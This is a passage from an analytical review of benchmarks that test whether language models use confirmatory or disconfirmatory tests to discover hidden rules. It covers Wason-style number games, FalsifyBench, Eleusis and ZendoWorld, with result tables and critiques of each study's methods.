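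New rules prevent a model from recalling the answer, but it may still remember from accounts of Wason's experiment that the rule was broader than people thought and that they should have tried to refute their guesses. Jhaveri and colleagues' prompt follows Wason's wording closely enough for a model to recognise the experiment and apply those lessons. FalsifyBench is more exposed to this problem despite its new material, because its hidden rule is always broader than the category behind the starting words. A model that had learned only to guess a broader rule than seems natural would have an advantage in all 100 games. The four-rule sets are less exposed, since the same triple can be paired with a very narrow rule or a very broad one.

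### Favourite guesses that match the list

Banatt and colleagues point out that hardly any test can separate "ascending" from "ascending, and the first number isn't 12". A player chooses the first because it is simpler, so rule discovery is possible only if the player and the designer have similar ideas about which rules are simple. This is another threat to validity, because a model might score well when the rules it tends to guess happen to be on the designer's list, even if it chooses its tests badly. The threat is greater when a language model wrote most of the list, as it did for Jhaveri and colleagues.

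One check is to count the episodes in which the model's first guess, made before any test, was right. The four-rule design limits these to 25% of episodes on average, because a guess can match only one of the four rules. The next table separates these early successes from those that came after testing.

| Model | Right before any test | Right only after testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0% | 11% |
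| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 18% | 5% | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 23% | 10% | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 15% | 26% | 41% |
| QwQ-32B | 11% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9% | 64% | 73% |

GPT-4o's successes all came before its first test, and it added none in the 45 turns of testing that followed. For the models without reasoning, success depends largely on whether their first guess is the rule, while for Gemini 2.5 Pro the first guess hardly matters. Reasoning raises Qwen3-32B's total only from 33% to 41%, but it raises the share it found through testing from 10% to 26%.

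This check misses some lucky guesses. Any correct guess counts, so a model may find the hidden rule on its fifth try by working through familiar ideas, regardless of its test results.

Jhaveri and colleagues therefore ran a second check, called a controlled prior. They gave the model a starting triple and a list of candidate rules that fit it, and told it that all were equally likely. Three Qwen3 reasoning models played 96 episodes (eight triples with 12 rules each) under each of two prompts, with five guesses and four tests per episode. The models found the rule in 69% to 79% of episodes. A player who ignored the tests and named five different candidates would succeed in 42%, so the models did learn from testing. Identifying one of 12 equally likely rules takes about 3.6 bits of information, and four well-chosen yes-or-no tests can provide up to 4, so the models could have done better.

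The I:C ratio still correlated with success in this setting (rank correlation 0.341, p = 0.021). Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the ratio reflects the quality of exploration and not a lucky match between the rules the model tends to guess and the list. The result supports them only weakly, because the correlation is modest and its 48 data points, which reuse the same three models and eight triples, aren't independent. For Qwen3-14B, a prompt that encouraged testing opposites raised the ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but success stayed at 79%. The check also makes the game much easier, because the model no longer has to think of the right rule. It shows that testing matters once the candidates are known, but not how much of a model's score in the full game comes from tending to guess the right rules.

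### What makes a rule hard in Eleusis

The Eleusis card game gives a clearer view of individual rules, because every model plays the same 26. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) reports how often 12 models found each rule, with 36 rounds per rule. The models always found "only red cards" but found "ranks come in pairs, each pair different from the last" in 8% of rounds.

Louapre measured each rule's complexity by the length and branching of the program that implements it. More complex rules tended to have lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.67. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because Louapre weighted length and branching to make the correlation as strong as possible. Even so, it leaves more than half of the variation in success rates unexplained.

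Familiarity accounts for some of the rest. Louapre says that "only face cards" is easier than the equally complex "only ace, 2 and 3", although the second rule isn't among the 26. The results provide better evidence. The models always found the rule that makes the player alternate between red and black cards. When the two groups were hearts with spades and clubs with diamonds, they found the rule in only 19% of rounds, although it is logically the same rule with the suits regrouped. They found "only prime ranks" in 94% of rounds and "only ranks 5 to 9" in 69%, although the two rules allow a similar number of cards.

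A rule is also harder to discover when few cards satisfy it. "Only aces" is simpler than "only even ranks", but it allows just one card in 13, so most tests end in a rejection that rules out very little. The player may not even be able to test an ace, since more than a third of random 12-card hands contain none. The models took longer to find this rule but still found it in 94% of rounds, compared with 100% for even ranks.

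The most puzzling result is that the models averaged 25 points on "only spades" but 20 on "no spades". Each rule accepts exactly the cards that the other rejects, so the same tests separate them equally well from their alternatives. The models nearly always found both rules, and the scoring rewards early answers and penalises wrong guesses, so the difference comes from how soon they answered and how often they guessed wrong. Hugging Face, which hosts a later version with 15 models, suggests that models may be biased towards one form. The sequence of accepted cards may also contribute. Under "only spades" it is a row of spades and the pattern is obvious, whereas under "no spades" it is a mixture of hearts, clubs and diamonds that also fits many rules about sequence, and the player has to notice which suit is missing.

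## Counting confirmatory and disconfirmatory tests in number games

Most earlier work on confirmation bias in language models gave a model a claim and looked at how it weighed the arguments for and against. O'Leary (2025) used Wason's task, but in a small study with two guesses per session. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, O'Leary judged how similar consecutive guesses were and did not analyse which triples the model chose to test. Jhaveri and colleagues made the model state a guess before every test, so they could check each triple against that guess.

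### The baseline experiment

The experiment used eight models from 2024 and 2025, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Three of them, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, can either answer directly or reason at length first. Jhaveri and colleagues tested these three both ways, which made eleven settings in total, six with reasoning and five without. They ran the same 80 episodes in every setting.

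The model is given the starting triple and must guess the rule before testing anything. It then tests one triple, gets a yes or no, and guesses again, repeating this for 45 tests even if it has already found the rule. It is never told whether a guess is right. Each answer must be a single line with either a rule or a triple. When a reasoning model plays, the program deletes its chain of reasoning before the next turn, so the model sees only its earlier one-line answers and the replies to its tests.

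Jhaveri and colleagues give an example of a bad episode, in which the hidden rule is "all numbers are even" and the starting triple is 12, −36, −36. The player guesses that the second and third numbers are equal. It then runs two confirmatory tests, 2-4-4 and 4-6-6, and repeats the guess after getting a yes to each.

To classify a test, a second language model (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B) translates the preceding guess into a short Python function, and a program runs the function on the proposed triple. The test is confirmatory if the function returns "true" and disconfirmatory otherwise. For the guess that the gaps between the numbers are positive and increasing, the function returns "true" for 1-2-4 and "false" for 1-3-5, where the gaps are equal. If the function crashes, the second model receives the error message and writes a new function. One of the researchers classified 200 tests by hand and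 agreed with the program on 197.

The I:C ratio for a setting is then

I:C = total disconfirmatory tests ÷ total confirmatory tests

where both totals run over all 80 episodes. Within an episode, the count stops at the first correct guess, or after 45 tests if there isn't one, so unsolved episodes supply most of the tests. The ratio is easier to read as the share of tests that were confirmatory:

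confirmatory share = 1 ÷ (1 + I:C)

A ratio of 1 means that half of the tests were confirmatory. A ratio of 0.15 gives 1 ÷ 1.15, or 87%.

We can't compare these ratios directly with those of Wason's students. Wason compared each reason with every later triple up to the first announcement, whereas Jhaveri and colleagues compare each triple only with the latest guess. Wason also averaged the students' individual ratios, so a student who wrote three triples counted as much as one who wrote ten.

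### Success and the ratio by model

The table gives the baseline results. The column for tests before success covers solved episodes only.

| Setting | Episodes solved | Tests before success | I:C ratio | Confirmatory share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without reasoning** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 5.0 | 0.35 | 74% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 3.0 | 0.72 | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 4.9 | 0.50 | 67% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | 9.4 | 0.37 | 73% |
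| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.0 | 0.25 | 80% |
| **With reasoning** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 10.9 | 0.15 | 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 7.4 | 0.19 | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 10.8 | 0.14 | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 35% | 8.1 | 0.32 | 76% |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 11.8 | 0.36 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 11.1 | 0.66 | 60% |

Models ran more confirmatory tests than disconfirmatory ones in every setting. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models solved more episodes, and reasoning helped at every size. Models solved an average of 42% of episodes in the reasoning settings and 19% in the others.

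Jhaveri and colleagues plot the ratio against success, separately for settings with and without reasoning. They find a statistically significant positive correlation in both groups, and the trend is stronger among the reasoning models. Their plots also include two other prompts that encourage players to look beyond their first idea, so each setting has three points. Calculated from the published figures, the rank correlation (1 if two lists are in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated) is about 0.75 for the 18 reasoning points and 0.54 for the other 15.

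With the baseline prompt alone, the correlation is 0.66 across the six reasoning settings and 0.80 across the five others. These figures agree with the published trend, although one unusual model could change them greatly. Across all eleven settings together, the correlation falls to 0.11. The ratio therefore helps predict which reasoning model will do better than another, but it is almost no help in predicting whether a reasoning model will do better than one that answers directly.

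Comparing solved and unsolved episodes within each setting gives mixed results. GPT-4o is excluded because it solved its nine episodes before testing anything. In six of the other ten settings, the ratio was higher in the solved episodes. The difference is clearest for the two most successful models. QwQ-32B had a ratio of 0.66 in the episodes it solved and 0.31 in those it didn't, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.85 and 0.56. In the other four settings, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with and without reasoning, the ratio was higher in the unsolved episodes.

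Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias makes discovery both slower and less frequent. The baseline comparison between models doesn't support the claim about speed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ratio of any reasoning model and needed 11.1 tests per solved episode, while Qwen3-14B had a much lower ratio and needed 7.4. But the comparison is weak evidence in either direction, because a model that solves only the easy episodes will look fast.

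### Reasoning raises success and lowers the ratio

The three Qwen3 models allow the clearest comparison because only the reasoning changes. When Qwen3-14B reasoned, its success rate rose from 23% to 34%, but its ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.19. The ratio also fell by more than half for the other two sizes. If a higher ratio means less confirmation bias, reasoning made all three models more biased even though they succeeded more often.

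The puzzle stands out more if we exclude episodes that a model solved before its first test. The next table gives counts out of 80 episodes.

| Model | Reasoning | Solved before any test | Solved after testing | Confirmatory share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 1 | 4 | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 | 10 | 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 14 | 4 | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 10 | 17 | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 18 | 8 | 67% |
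| Qwen3-32B | On | 12 | 21 | 88% |

Across the three models, reasoning tripled the number of episodes solved after testing, from 16 to 48, while the tests themselves became more confirmatory.

Jhaveri and colleagues notice that reasoning doesn't raise the ratio and infer that its benefits don't come from reduced confirmation bias. That seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with their introduction, which says that recent models with longer reasoning show lower confirmation bias. At baseline, the ratio averages 0.30 for the reasoning settings and 0.44 for the others.

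Part of the answer may be that reasoning helps a model with every part of the game except choosing between confirmatory and disconfirmatory tests. The model also has to think of possible rules, remember which triples got a yes, and drop a guess when an answer contradicts it. The ratio doesn't measure any of these skills. A player can improve its ratio by running a disconfirmatory test even if it then ignores the answer and repeats the guess that the answer refuted.

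It also matters which confirmatory test the player picks. In the illustration with 12, −36, −36, the player could have tested 1-3-3. This triple fits the guess that the second and third numbers are equal, so the test would count as confirmatory, but the answer would have been no, which would have refuted the guess. The player's mistake was to choose even numbers every time. A reasoning model that varied the features its guess doesn't mention could refute many wrong guesses with confirmatory tests alone. It is unknown whether the Qwen3 models did this, because the ratio counts both 2-4-4 and 1-3-3 simply as confirmatory.

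### Deliberate and accidental disconfirmation

The ratio may have been higher without reasoning because many of the disconfirmatory tests were accidents. The program checks only whether the triple fits the guess, so it counts an attempt to confirm the guess that fails through an arithmetic error the same way as a deliberate attempt to refute it.

Suppose that a player always intends to run a confirmatory test but fails with probability e. Its ratio will be

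I:C = e ÷ (1 − e)

An e of 42% gives a ratio of 0.72, Qwen3-14B's score without reasoning, and an e of 16% gives 0.19, its score with reasoning. Both scores could therefore come from a player that never tried to refute its own hypothesis and only became more careful.

The 42% error rate is less surprising given how little room these models had to check their work. Without reasoning, Qwen3-14B produced an average of 7.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, barely enough to write down the triple. With reasoning, it produced 1,179. Some guesses also require calculation. One model guessed that the numbers formed a geometric progression with a common ratio of −3, and to confirm this it would have had to produce something like 2, −6, 18 without working it out first.

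The pattern across model sizes suggests that accidents aren't the whole explanation. A small model should make the most slips, but without reasoning, Qwen3-8B had a ratio of 0.35, compared with 0.72 for Qwen3-14B and 0.50 for Qwen3-32B. GPT-4o, which also answered directly, had a ratio of only 0.25. Smaller models might make simpler guesses that are easier to follow, or larger models might have deliberately tried to refute their guesses more often.

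The disconfirmatory tests that Jhaveri and colleagues print don't establish whether models were deliberately testing against their guesses. After guessing that the numbers are strictly decreasing, a model tested 1-2-3, which looks like a deliberate reversal. After guessing that all numbers are prime, a model tested 2-4-35. It may have been checking whether non-primes were allowed, or it may have lost track of its guess.

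Wason could consult his students' written reasons, but the one-line format leaves the models no room for theirs. FalsifyBench avoids this problem by pairing each test with a hypothesis and an explanation. The judge decides separately whether the player meant to confirm or falsify the hypothesis and whether the items actually fit it. If a test meant to confirm the hypothesis contains an item that doesn't fit, the judge's two answers show that the mismatch was an accident. Bertolazzi and colleagues class a test as confirmatory or disconfirmatory by what the player expected.

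By this measure, the reasoning models in FalsifyBench generally falsified their guesses more often than the other models did, and the models that falsified most were nearly always those that tried least to confirm. This fits the idea that reasoning removes accidental disconfirmatory tests and adds deliberate ones. But the comparison is between different models playing a word game, not between the same model with reasoning on and off. Asking the model before each test in the number game which answer it expects would check the idea more directly.

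### Checks on the recorded guess

The ratio is also meaningful only if the model has its announced guess in mind when it picks the next triple. To check this, Jhaveri and colleagues took 100 guesses that Qwen3-8B had made with reasoning on, returned the model to the same point in each game ten times, and had it guess again each time. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that, on average, 81.6% of the new guesses agreed with the original. In 88 of the 100 cases, the original guess agreed with the majority of the new ones.

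Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the announced rule generally reflects the model's dominant hypothesis. New guesses agreed with the original 82% of the time, but the 18% that disagreed exceeds the share of tests that were disconfirmatory, which was only about 13% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning at baseline. If the model sometimes changes its guess between announcing it and choosing a triple, some of those disconfirmatory tests may have been confirmatory tests of a different guess. Conversely, a triple meant to refute the new guess might fit the old one and be counted as confirmatory. The check covered only one small model in one mode, and did not include the settings without reasoning, where the ratio is hardest to interpret.

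A second check suggests that such changes of mind may be common. When an answer doesn't follow the required format, the program discards it, reminds the model of the format, and lets it try again. The models without reasoning had to retry on fewer than 1% of turns, and the reasoning models on 36% to 47%. These figures come from a tenth of the test episodes and exclude GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most often, the reasoning model stated a rule when it was supposed to propose a triple. Jhaveri and colleagues correctly treat this as a formatting error, but the model had also just used a thousand tokens to arrive at that rule. If the rule differed from the recorded guess, the model may then have chosen a triple to test the discarded rule, and the program would have compared that triple with the recorded guess. This would tend to make confirmatory tests look disconfirmatory and raise the ratio,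 so it can't explain why reasoning models have low ratios. Their true ratios may be even lower.

Jhaveri and colleagues found no strong correlation between the retry rate and either success or the ratio, and conclude that retries don't explain the differences in performance. This conclusion is more convincing for comparisons among reasoning models than for the effect of reasoning itself, because retries were almost absent in one mode and frequent in the other, and the ratio dropped between the same two modes. Even among the five reasoning models they checked, the two with the fewest retries at baseline (QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B) had the highest ratios, though five models are too few to show much.

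### The relation between the guess and the rule

Bertolazzi and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the ratio ignores how the guess relates to the hidden rule. You can't tell whether the player chose the right kind of test without knowing whether the guess was too narrow or too broad. Unlike Jhaveri and colleagues' work, FalsifyBench records how the guess relates to the rule at every test.

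Jhaveri and colleagues have not responded to FalsifyBench by name. Their closest reply is that their hidden rules are mostly broad, which makes overly narrow guesses more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Even in the failure they illustrate, the guess "the second and third numbers are equal" only partly overlaps with the rule "all numbers are even", rather than falling inside it. The confirmatory test 1-3-3 fits that guess but breaks the rule, so it would have shown that the guess was wrong.

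Their own results show how much the I:C ratio varies with the hidden rule. The table gives the reasoning models' baseline ratio for each type of rule.

| Model | Ordering | Parity | Sign | Number properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
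| QwQ-32B | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

Every model had its lowest ratio on the sign rules and its highest, or joint highest, on the number properties. QwQ-32B looks strongly biased on the sign rules, where its ratio was 0.14 and 88% of its tests were confirmatory. With the same prompt, its ratio on number properties was 0.93, which is close to an even split.

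The hidden rule can affect the player's choices only through the answers to its tests. When a guess is too narrow, every confirmatory test gets a yes, and the player has no obvious reason to try something else. It may continue this way for all 45 tests, in which case the episode adds many confirmatory tests and a failure to the data. When a confirmatory test gets a no, the player has to reconsider its guess. A low ratio can therefore be partly a result of being stuck on a wrong guess, as well as a cause of it. This makes the correlation between the ratio and success weaker evidence that confirmatory testing causes failure.

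The ratio can still be useful. In the word games of FalsifyBench, where the guess was usually too narrow, Bertolazzi and colleagues found that avoiding confirmatory tests was a reliable sign that a model would falsify its wrong guesses. We can't assume the same for the number game, because it mixes very narrow rules with broad ones.

Jhaveri and colleagues already translate every guess into a Python function and have written every hidden rule as one. Running both functions on all eight million triples between −99 and 100 would show, for each test, whether the guess was too narrow, was too broad or partly overlapped the rule within that range. They have published the full model outputs, so anyone could do this without running the models again.

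## Whether the chosen tests were informative

The word game FalsifyBench records how each guess relates to the hidden rule, so Bertolazzi and colleagues could check which tests exposed a wrong guess, as well as which ones the player had meant as a challenge. In their June 2026 study, they ran 12 models through the same 100 games. A player had 20 turns and used each one either to test three words or to guess the rule. A test got a yes only if all three words fitted the rule.

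GPT-5.2-Chat, a reasoning model, did best, solving 75% of its games. The best of the instruction-tuned models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, solved 41%. The reasoning models ran at medium effort, and all 12 are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

One of GPT-5.2-Chat's successful games shows how much two disconfirmatory tests can differ. The hidden rule was "body part", and the starting words were "thermoreceptor", "lateral line" and "third eye", all sense organs.

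| Words tested | Guess at the time | Kind of test | Answer | Refutes the guess? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| electroreceptor, Jacobson's organ, ampullae of Lorenzini | Organs that detect stimuli in the environment | Confirmatory | Yes | No |
| retina, cochlea, neuron | Structures that detect specific stimuli | Disconfirmatory | No | No |
| magnetoreceptor, infrared pit organ, taste bud | Organs for senses beyond the usual five | Disconfirmatory | Yes | Yes |
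| retina, cochlea, olfactory epithelium | Sensory structures other than the main human ones | Disconfirmatory | Yes | Yes |
| heart, kidney, lung | Structures involved in perception | Disconfirmatory | Yes | Yes |

The model made one wrong guess before correctly guessing "anatomical body parts" on turn 7. Its second test taught it little. The model thought the rule might be about the senses, so it included "neuron" to see whether something other than a sense organ would pass. The judge did not accept a nerve cell as a body part and answered no, which was also what the model's idea predicted. If the model had used "heart" instead, the answer would have been yes, and it could have dropped that idea on turn 2.

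### How often a test refuted the guess

Bertolazzi and colleagues call the share of tests that refute the current guess the conclusive falsification rate. To calculate it, they had GPT-5-mini compare each guess with the hidden rule and label the pair with one of the five relations described earlier. A test refutes the guess if its words fit the guess but the answer is no, or if they don't fit the guess but the answer is yes. In the game above, three of the five tests refute the guess, so the rate is 60%.

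GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, had the highest average rate, at 59.2%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B reached 53.4% and GPT-5.2-Chat 49.5%. GPT-5-Nano reached 26.6%, and Llama-4-Maverick had the lowest rate, at 18.0%.

Models that ran more confirmatory tests had lower falsification rates, with a rank correlation of −0.937 across the 12 models. Much of this follows from how the games work, since the guess was usually too narrow for a confirmatory test to refute. For Llama-4-Maverick, 81.8% of tests were confirmatory. Only the other 18.2% could have refuted a narrow guess, and its falsification rate was almost exactly 18.2%. The correlation is a useful check that confirmatory testing was a poor strategy in this benchmark, but it would probably be weaker in a game with a more even mix of narrow and broad guesses.

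A higher rate isn't always better, either. A correct guess can't be refuted, so a player lowers its rate by checking the right category once more before answering. This may partly explain why GPT-5.2-Chat solved the most games with only the third-highest rate. It also needed the fewest turns per solved game, 5.6, while most models needed between 8 and 11.

The rate also counts refutations that the player fails to notice. In the failed "artifact" game described earlier, GPT-5.2-Chat was considering the idea that every word contains the letter "o". It tested "chair", "car" and "computer" and got a yes, which refutes the idea because the first two words have no "o". On the next turn, the model gave the idea as its answer, with the false explanation that all three words contain the letter.

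### Overlapping categories and spelling

Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that failed games had more guesses that only partly overlapped the rule. In successful games, the player usually moved from narrower categories to broader ones, such as from "sense organ" to "body part", and each wrong guess was too narrow. Partly overlapping guesses made up nearly 40% of GPT-5.2-Chat's test turns in the games it lost, 27 percentage points more than in the games it won. The gap was 22 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 21 for GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

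Either kind of test can refute an overlapping guess, but the player then has to work out what to change. Suppose the rule is "artifact" and the guess is "parts of a machine". A yes to "chair" shows that the guess is too narrow, but dropping machines altogether could lead to "solid objects", which is too broad. The player still has to find the feature that matters, which is that people made the thing.

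Some guesses were about the words' form rather than their meaning, for example that all the words had two syllables or started with the same letter. Bertolazzi and colleagues searched the guesses for terms such as "syllable", "prefix" and "rhyme", then counted the games with at least one match. They found matches in 97.6% of GLM-5's failed games, 92.0% of GPT-5.2-Chat's and 84.4% of GPT-OSS-120B's. The weaker models made such guesses in fewer of their failed games. GPT-5-Nano made them in 36.4% of its failed games and 25.0% of its successful ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

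Counting the games that include a guess about spelling exaggerates the evidence that thinking about spelling made the stronger models fail. A failed game lasts all 20 turns, while GPT-5.2-Chat's successful games averaged fewer than six, so a failed game has more than three times as many chances to include such a guess. In the "artifact" game, the first guess about spelling came on turn 6, immediately after the judge had rejected "tangible physical objects", when the model seems to have run out of plausible categories. Comparing only the first five turns of won and lost games would show whether guesses about spelling come before a model gets stuck or after.

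### Does disconfirmatory testing drive success?

Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that the capacity for disconfirmatory testing is the "primary driver" of success. They have two main pieces of evidence. Across the 12 models, the average share of confirmatory tests had a rank correlation of −0.779 with the success rate. They also fitted a logistic regression, a model that predicts the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, to all 1,200 games:

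log-odds of success = 1.955 − 4.148 × b − 0.123 × j + u

Here b is the share of the game's tests that were confirmatory, from 0 to 1, and j is 1 if a human check found a judging error and 0 otherwise. The last term, u, allows some models to be better than others overall. For an average model and no judging error, the equation predicts success in 88% of games when no tests are confirmatory, 47% when half are, and 10% when all are. The effect of judging errors was small and could easily be zero.

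The first correlation could arise because strong models run more disconfirmatory tests and are also better at everything else. The regression addresses this by including u, so that the estimate relies heavily on differences between games played by the same model. Those differences were large. GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were 20% confirmatory in the games it won and 50% in the games it lost. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 17% and 53%.

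The regression relating confirmatory testing to failure has no term for the hidden rule. "Artifact", the hardest rule, also had the highest share of confirmatory tests, perhaps because a player who can't think of a broader category has nothing else to test. If so, hard rules caused both the confirmatory testing and the failures, and the estimated effect of testing would include the effect of rule difficulty. Adding a term for each of the five rules would be a simple way to check this.

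A similar problem arises within a single rule. A player who guesses that the rule is about the senses will test "heart, kidney, lung" only if they already suspect that the rule could be wider. The choice of test therefore partly reflects which other rules the player has thought of. If one player thinks of more possible rules than another, that player would have both a higher share of disconfirmatory tests and a higher success rate.

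The claim that disconfirmatory testing helps in these games is well supported, because the guesses were usually too narrow. But the regression can't show that such testing is the main cause, because it includes no other causes, such as the quality of the guesses, for comparison.

### ZendoWorld and its agents

Expected information gain takes into account every rule still possible, not only the player's current guess, as the conclusive falsification rate does. *Playing ZendoWorld* (July 2026, since revised) estimates expected information gain for a game with 3D scenes.

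Each scene contains one to seven blocks, wedges and pyramids in red, blue or yellow. The pieces can stand, lie down, touch, point at or sit on top of one another, which allows about 10¹⁸ arrangements. The revised version has 28 hidden rules, and each agent plays each rule five times with different random seeds. Some rules count one thing ("at least three blue pieces"), others compare counts or depend on whether a count is odd or even, and the hardest combine conditions or involve relations between pieces ("exactly two doorstops on top of wedges"). A doorstop is a wedge in one of its lying positions.

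On each turn, the agent describes a new scene and predicts whether it fits the rule. A program draws the scene and gives the answer. If the prediction was right, the agent may guess the rule. The game ends when the agent finds the rule or has collected 30 labelled scenes.

The study built three agents around a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text:

- The prompted agent simply asks the model for a scene or a rule.
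- The Bayesian agent has the model propose many rules, weights them by how well they fit the evidence, and uses those weights to pick the best of ten candidate scenes.
- The program-search agent has the model list the objects in each image, and a separate program then searches for a rule that fits the lists. The model proposes the scenes, with the best rules so far in its prompt.

A fourth, engineered agent shows roughly how well a player could do. It has a vision system trained on these scenes, searches for rules in the formal language used to define the hidden ones, and picks the scenes that best distinguish between its candidate rules. The researchers deliberately left one concept, "the same number of", out of its vocabulary.

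The revised study tested four models (GPT-5-mini, Terra, and one each from the Gemma and Qwen families) at a low reasoning setting, so its results provide little evidence about what models can do with more time to think. The table shows GPT-5-mini's results on the 22 rules from the first version, with 110 games in each cell. In the second condition, the agent reads an exact written description of each scene instead of seeing the image.

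| Agent | Games won with images | Games won with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 95% | 95% |
| Prompted | 45% | 54% |
| Program search | 18% | 53% |
| Bayesian | 14% | 24% |

Misreading the images was clearly the main problem for the program-search agent, which won almost three times as many games when it received descriptions of the scenes. It mattered less for the other two agents. Even with perfect information about every scene, one still lost about half of its games and the other about three quarters. The engineered agent lost only the five games with the rule "the same number of blue pieces and red pieces", which it could not represent.

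The agent's design can matter as much as the model. With written descriptions and all 28 rules, the prompted agent won 59% of its 140 games with Terra, 44% with GPT-5-mini, 34% with Gemma and 2% with Qwen. The program-search agent won 49% with Qwen. According to the study, smaller open models often wrote rules the system couldn't interpret when they had to do everything themselves, so Qwen's 2% may be due more to formatting errors than to weak reasoning.

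Stronger models didn't solve the problem in the first version of the study. Using images, the prompted agent won 45% of its games with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18% with Claude Opus 4.8. Claude's predictions about its own scenes were right 29% of the time, below the 50% expected from coin flips, which suggests a systematic error. Since the agent loses its chance to guess when a prediction is wrong, it would have had few opportunities to win.

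### Information gained per test

The study estimates a scene's expected information gain using the 20 most probable rules that fit everything the agent has seen so far, with simpler rules generally more probable. It weights each rule by its probability and checks how evenly the rules' predictions for the new scene are split. The calculation uses the games with written descriptions, so trouble reading images doesn't affect it.

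The engineered agent's scenes yielded 0.542 bits on average, about what a scene yields when 88% of the probability is on one answer and 12% on the other. Random scenes yielded 0.392 bits, equivalent to a split of 92 to 8. Every agent that relied on a language model gained less than 0.25 bits, equivalent to a split of 96 to 4 or more uneven.

The study suggests that the language models kept proposing scenes much like the ones they had already seen. After about ten examples, the prompted and Bayesian agents gained almost no information from new ones. The Bayesian agent is designed to choose informative scenes, but it judges them by its own list of rules. If the list contains neither the right rule nor anything close to it, a scene that distinguishes between the listed rules may not help the agent find the right one.

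The gap is harder to interpret because the agents stopped at different points. An agent that wins quickly stops while many rules are still possible, whereas a losing agent keeps proposing scenes until it has 30 examples and few simple rules remain. This lowers the losing agent's average even if its early scenes were good. The random scenes came from a variant of the engineered agent, which also tends to win, so stopping early raised their average too.

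The game also rewards uninformative tests, because an agent earns a guess only by predicting the answer correctly. An agent that always chose the most informative scenes, where a yes and a no are equally likely, would earn a guess on only half of its turns. One that proposed near-copies of earlier scenes would earn a guess almost every time. The prompted agent is told to propose a "maximally informative" scene, but it would still be useful to see the same measurement in a version where agents can guess without first making a correct prediction.

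Choosing informative tests helped the engineered agent surprisingly little. With written descriptions, it won 135 of 140 games when it chose its scenes carefully and 134 when it chose them at random. Both versions could search the rules efficiently and received a counterexample after each wrong guess, and with those advantages 30 examples were enough. Poor choice of tests is therefore unlikely to have been the main reason the language models lost. Their tests were worse than random, but a player who could find the rules that fit the evidence would have done well even with random tests. Giving the language models random scenes would show how much of the remaining gap comes from their choice of tests.

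Newer models may also choose better experiments than these. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 choose biology experiments from a fixed set of options. It compared these choices with random ones and with those of a system that simulates the outcome of each experiment and picks the one with the highest expected information gain. The simulating system needed 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random choice to reach the same confidence in the right conclusion. It was only slightly ahead of Opus 5, which implies that Opus 5 did considerably better than random. The two results don't conflict, because choosing from a list is easier than inventing a scene from 10¹⁸ possibilities.

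### Labelling scenes correctly without finding the rule

One agent in the revised ZendoWorld study predicted the right answer for 80.7% of its scenes but won only 15.7% of its games. In the study's first version, the Bayesian agent predicted 75.2% of answers correctly, the most of any agent, but had the lowest win rate.

A wrong rule can give the right answer for nearly every scene. For example, if the hidden rule is "an odd number of upside-down yellow pieces", a player who believes it is "exactly one upside-down yellow piece" mislabels only scenes with three, five or seven such pieces. If all colours and positions were equally likely, these would make up about 2% of seven-piece scenes and a smaller share of scenes with fewer pieces. The program would still reject the guess, because it accepts only rules that are logically equivalent to the hidden one.

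This guess is also too narrow. To refute it, the player has to either deliberately build a scene with three upside-down yellow pieces or wait for the counterexample that follows a wrong guess.

The other reason is that the agents predicted answers for scenes they had chosen themselves. An agent that proposes slight variations on earlier scenes will find the answers easy to predict, so high accuracy can be a sign of uninformative tests. People's results fit this pattern, since they predicted only 53.9% of answers correctly but won far more games than the agents built on language models. However, careless predictions could also explain people's low accuracy. The engineered agent, which chose the most informative scenes, was right 68.2% of the time, so neither high nor low accuracy is a reliable sign of a player's skill.

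The study also scores each guess by how much of the hidden rule's logical structure it contains. In unsuccessful games, this score often fell towards the end for both people and agents. When the rule was "at least three red pieces and exactly one pyramid", one person and the prompted agent both had it almost right by their seventh guess. Each then received a counterexample, changed too much, and moved further from the answer.

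### People playing the same games

The human study had 19 participants and used six of the rules. Participants played a total of 60 games, ten per rule, and won 44 (73.3%). The table compares their results with the prompted agent's.

| Hidden rule | People | GPT-5-mini, images | Terra, images | Terra, descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three yellow blocks | 10/10 | 4/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| All three shapes present | 9/10 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 |
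| A yellow piece on top of a "cheesecake" (a wedge in its other lying position) | 8/10 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 |
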